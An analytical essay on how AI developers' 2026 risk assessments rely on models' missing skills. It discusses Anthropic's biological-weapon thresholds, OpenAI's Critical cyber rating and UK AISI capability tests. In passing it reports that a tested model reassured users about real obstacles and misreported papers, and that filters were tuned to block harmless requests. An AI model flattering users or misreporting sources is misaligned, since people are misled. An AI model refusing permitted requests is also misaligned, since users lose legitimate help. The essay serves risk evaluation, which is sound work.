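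Finally, the company that writes a report chooses the cases. Anthropic included the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to classify their techniques, and it describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel rather than typical. It has mixed incentives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is. OALABS does not develop the models it wrote about, so its evidence is a useful check on Anthropic's.

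Selection bias does little to weaken evidence that something is possible, but it can greatly distort estimates of how often it happens. Anthropic could reduce this bias by publishing how many attempted intrusions failed in a random sample of banned accounts.

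## How risk assessments of 2026 argue from missing skills

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before there are any reports of its misuse. In 2025 they could often support a release by pointing to something the model did badly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss's scores on ProtocolQA. By late 2026 OpenAI no longer made this argument about cyberattacks, and Anthropic no longer relied on it for known biological and chemical weapons but still used it for novel ones.

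### OpenAI's Critical level in cyber

OpenAI's highest capability level is Critical, one step above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical in cyber. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, with no human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. To place a model below Critical, a developer therefore has to show that the model meets neither condition.

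OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026 it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, and a few weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged what the model can do with suitable tools, and did not count a lack of tools as protection.

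The case for releasing Astra then depends on safeguards, which need their own evidence. An earlier essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found decent evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were robust, but not enough for a full safety case. It also found that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

Anthropic makes a similar case about cyber risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. In response, Anthropic set Fable's filters to block some harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

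### Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons

The same system card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic had updated its threshold for novel weapons shortly before, in its *Risk Report* (2026).

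Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but judges that it falls short of CB-2. This second judgement is a component-based risk argument, and Anthropic names four missing components:

- *Original ideas.* The model recombined published knowledge and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.
- *Strategic judgement.* It accepted the user's framing, reassured people about real obstacles until they challenged it, and missed how errors build up over a long project.
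- *Accurate use of the literature.* It almost never invented a citation but sometimes misreported what a paper had found.
- *Technical calibration.* It stated guesses as firm figures and made plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

Anthropic tested for these skills both in the model alone and in people working with it. Outside experts and Anthropic's science fellows mostly used an earlier version without refusals that had web search and research tools. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading one. The biology experts' median was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it 3, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

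The automated tests would not have supported the same conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic also found that the model matched the best of 57 specialists on a test of designing genetic sequences. The company regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, so its conclusion rests mainly on qualities that people have to judge.

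Two of the automated tests also varied the resources available to the model. In one, models had to predict whether altered proteins would assemble correctly, with or without a specialist model. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of the specialist model. In the other, Anthropic repeated the sequence-design test but gave each model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but it also had twice the text allowance and twelve times as long to run its tools, so the improvement cannot be credited to the reports alone.

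### How much the expert exercises can show

*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts. Suppose one expert in ten could get world-leading help from the model. A panel of ten would then have a 35% chance of including no such expert, and a panel of three a 73% chance. The absence of a 4 is therefore fairly weak evidence about what the most skilled users could achieve.

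The reviewers also think Anthropic may have given the model too little computing power in the sequence-design test. They estimate that the human participants had resources worth two to ten times as much. More computing power might have raised the model's scores, but this matters less for the CB-2 judgement because the model already did well on the test and Anthropic did not rely on it to show a missing skill.

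The use of a version without refusals is a more important problem. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses than the released model, so tests on it could understate the released model's skills. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

The four missing components also do not limit risk equally. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A competent specialist could therefore make up for much of the model's poor calibration and misreporting of papers. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could presumably hire such specialists. Original ideas and strategic judgement are harder to replace, because the people who could supply them are the scarce experts the threshold is about. The argument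 would be stronger if it rested only on the model's lack of original ideas and strategic judgement.

Another exercise directly tested whether a model could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

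This seems to be only weak evidence against relying on missing expertise, because the exercise was very small. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would have proved little, since it would happen one time in ten if both kinds of team were equally good. Every team also used the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. Specialists in plant disease are also not necessarily the world-leading experts that CB-2 concerns.

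Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that teams again worked with the model for 16 hours, and that no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new or important. Teams also had problems with the software and tools around the model, which better software might fix.

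Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without Mythos 5.2. The figure for the older Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the estimates are right, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven and a half times as fast and Opus 5.5 made it about four times as fast. The time saved doesn't count towards CB-2, which concerns expertise, but the recorded intrusions showed that saving labour can also increase risk by allowing more attempts.

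### What the UK government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether tools could make up for a missing skill in biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with people who have PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on open-ended biology questions. The best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score.

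In a separate test, models had to complete a biological design at a computer, using web search and specialist software. They could find the information they needed in online databases, even when the instructions did not say exactly what to look for or where. But even with these tools, they struggled to complete the whole design, for example because they put the parts together in the wrong order.

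A model that fails one test can still help people substantially with other tasks. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a laboratory procedure. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people using a model as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

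News reports can repeat such a finding after the models have changed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) cited the design failure in October 2026, but AISI had tested models released no later than October 2025. Mythos 5.1's results on its two long virology tasks suggest that newer models are better at completing a whole design, but those tasks differed from AISI's, so the results do not show that the gap AISI found has closed.

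The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber results give a better idea of how quickly a gap can close. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, replacing its November 2025 estimate of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* bases the newer estimate on each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

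If the horizon is now L₀ and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches L is

t = d × log₂(L / L₀).

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. On the earlier trend, in which horizons doubled every 4.7 months, models would have taken about 23 months to reach eight hours. Yet by the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI does not know whether this is a new trend or a single jump. Still, a developer that used the earlier trend to predict how long the gap would last would have been wrong by more than a year.

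These tests used a simple scaffold and a limit on how much text a model could process. AISI chose these conditions to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons.

A gap can also narrow between releases. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed only the first of AISI's two simulated attacks. An updated version completed both, succeeding in six of ten attempts at the first and three of ten at the second.

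### Bottlenecks and who supplies them

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives advice on choosing which missing skills to examine. It recommends that developers set out the steps in an attack, in order, and state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker has. It then recommends using workshops and simulated incidents to find the bottlenecks, which can occur at any stage, where help from AI would be necessary or especially valuable. Developers can then concentrate their safeguards on preventing the model from helping at those stages.

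After its trial of people using chatbots, RAND advised testers to measure how much AI helps at the bottlenecks. Such measurements complement workshops, which can produce a plausible list of obstacles but cannot show how much a model reduces them. Testers could have every participant attempt each bottleneck, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend for the segments of a laboratory procedure.

Which step is the bottleneck depends on who is helping. In the clock example, an owner without a model has a 5% chance of doing the handwork successfully and a 30% chance of understanding the manual. The handwork is the bottleneck until the retired clockmaker takes it over, and then understanding the manual becomes the bottleneck. A developer that measured only the handwork would miss the step where its model was about to matter most. The Forum recommends regularly updating the assumptions behind these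 assessments, which would help if developers also checked what new tools had become available.

The Forum also describes gaps in developers' thresholds. Most thresholds cover either help for people with little cyber expertise or attacks that run without human involvement, and few cover highly skilled attackers. Terms such as "significant" uplift have no agreed meaning. It is also unclear how to weigh a small amount of help for many novices against a great deal of help for one capable group.

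Some thresholds depend on more than what the model can do. Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is met if a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A missing skill is not enough to show whether a model meets this threshold, because the expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what other help they have. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses both cyber and biological risks against the company's capability levels, and covers elicitation and independent outside testing.

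### The case for relying on a missing skill

Defenders of these arguments can reasonably say that a gap reduces risk even if a tool or helper might fill it. Someone has to know what is missing, find help and pay for it, combine it with the rest of the work and check the result. Anthropic's science fellows, who have technical training, had to rely on their own expertise to ask the model useful questions. AISI's models could not finish the design reliably even with search tools and specialist software.

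The protection depends on how many people can get the help. Let p₀ be the chance of completing a step without it, p₁ the chance with it, and q the share of people who can get it. The average chance of completing the step is

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀.

The clockmaker raises the chance of successful handwork from 5% to 80%. If every owner had a clockmaker, about 58% of model-assisted restorations would succeed. If only one owner in ten could find a willing clockmaker, the average chance of successful handwork would be 12.5%, so the missing skill would still prevent most restorations and about 9% would succeed.

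Experts willing to help a harmful project may be rare, which would keep q low, whereas a toolkit such as Incalmo is easy to copy. A skill gap that only a rare expert can fill therefore protects for longer than one that a program can fill. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on scarce expertise in CB-2, provided the model cannot supply that expertise itself.

A developer that knows which skill a model lacks can also watch for that skill to appear. If a model has failed at the same stage for a year and then succeeds, the developer has a specific reason to reassess the risk. A developer that looked only at an overall score might miss that change.

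### The case against, and how the assessments respond

Critics reply that developers measure the gap at one moment and in one setup, then treat it as a property of the model. AISI's work on scaffolds gives an example from software engineering, where the best scaffolds built by other people in late 2024 raised average success on a standard test by almost 40%. Even the newest model in a simple scaffold usually did worse than the best agent built on the previous generation. The difference has narrowed recently, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test has become too easy.

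| Assessment | Missing skill | How testers looked for it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry | Original ideas, judgement, accurate use of papers, calibration | People using the model with search and research tools; automated tests with code | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2, biology and chemistry | Feasible plans, judgement of what is new | Teams using the model for 16 hours | CB-2 not reached |
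| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cyber | None claimed | Automated tests and expert assessments, judged with "the right tools and access" | Critical |
| AISI, biology | Completing one design from start to finish | Model with search and specialist software | AISI sets no level |
| AISI, cyber | None claimed | Model in a simple scaffold with a text limit | AISI sets no level |

Anthropic responds most directly to the objection about tools. It reports that better harnesses and prompts partly corrected the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is the right kind of evidence, because the testers tried to fill the gaps before basing an argument on them. But the system card does not give scores with and without the improved harness, so readers cannot tell how much it helped or how hard the testers tried.

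The assessment also partly addresses the objection about helpers, since both experts and generalists worked with the model. The generalists' success in the crop exercise is the result that fits the assessment's conclusion least well. Anthropic judges that the model has not reached CB-2 but still restricts access to its more sensitive biology capabilities, so the released model would have extra protection even if that judgement were wrong.

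The main answer to the objection about new releases is to assess models frequently. Anthropic published its judgement on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Mythos 5.2 with a new judgement ten weeks later. This covers new models but not a better tool for an old model, which Lee and colleagues would also treat as a reason to reassess.

Outsiders could check whether a gap in a model's skills is as wide as its developer believes. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 judgement found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to verify its CB-2 assessment before release, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. They propose that an independent assessor see all the unpublished evidence and publish its own conclusions, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

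Mowshowitz also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic has numerical thresholds for its automated tests, but Mythos 5.1 has already passed several of them without reaching CB-2. It is less clear what feasibility score from a human team would be enough. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that these exercises would reveal it in advance. The time limit partly supports that doubt, because participants had 16 hours with the model, while a well-resourced team could spend months learning to use one.
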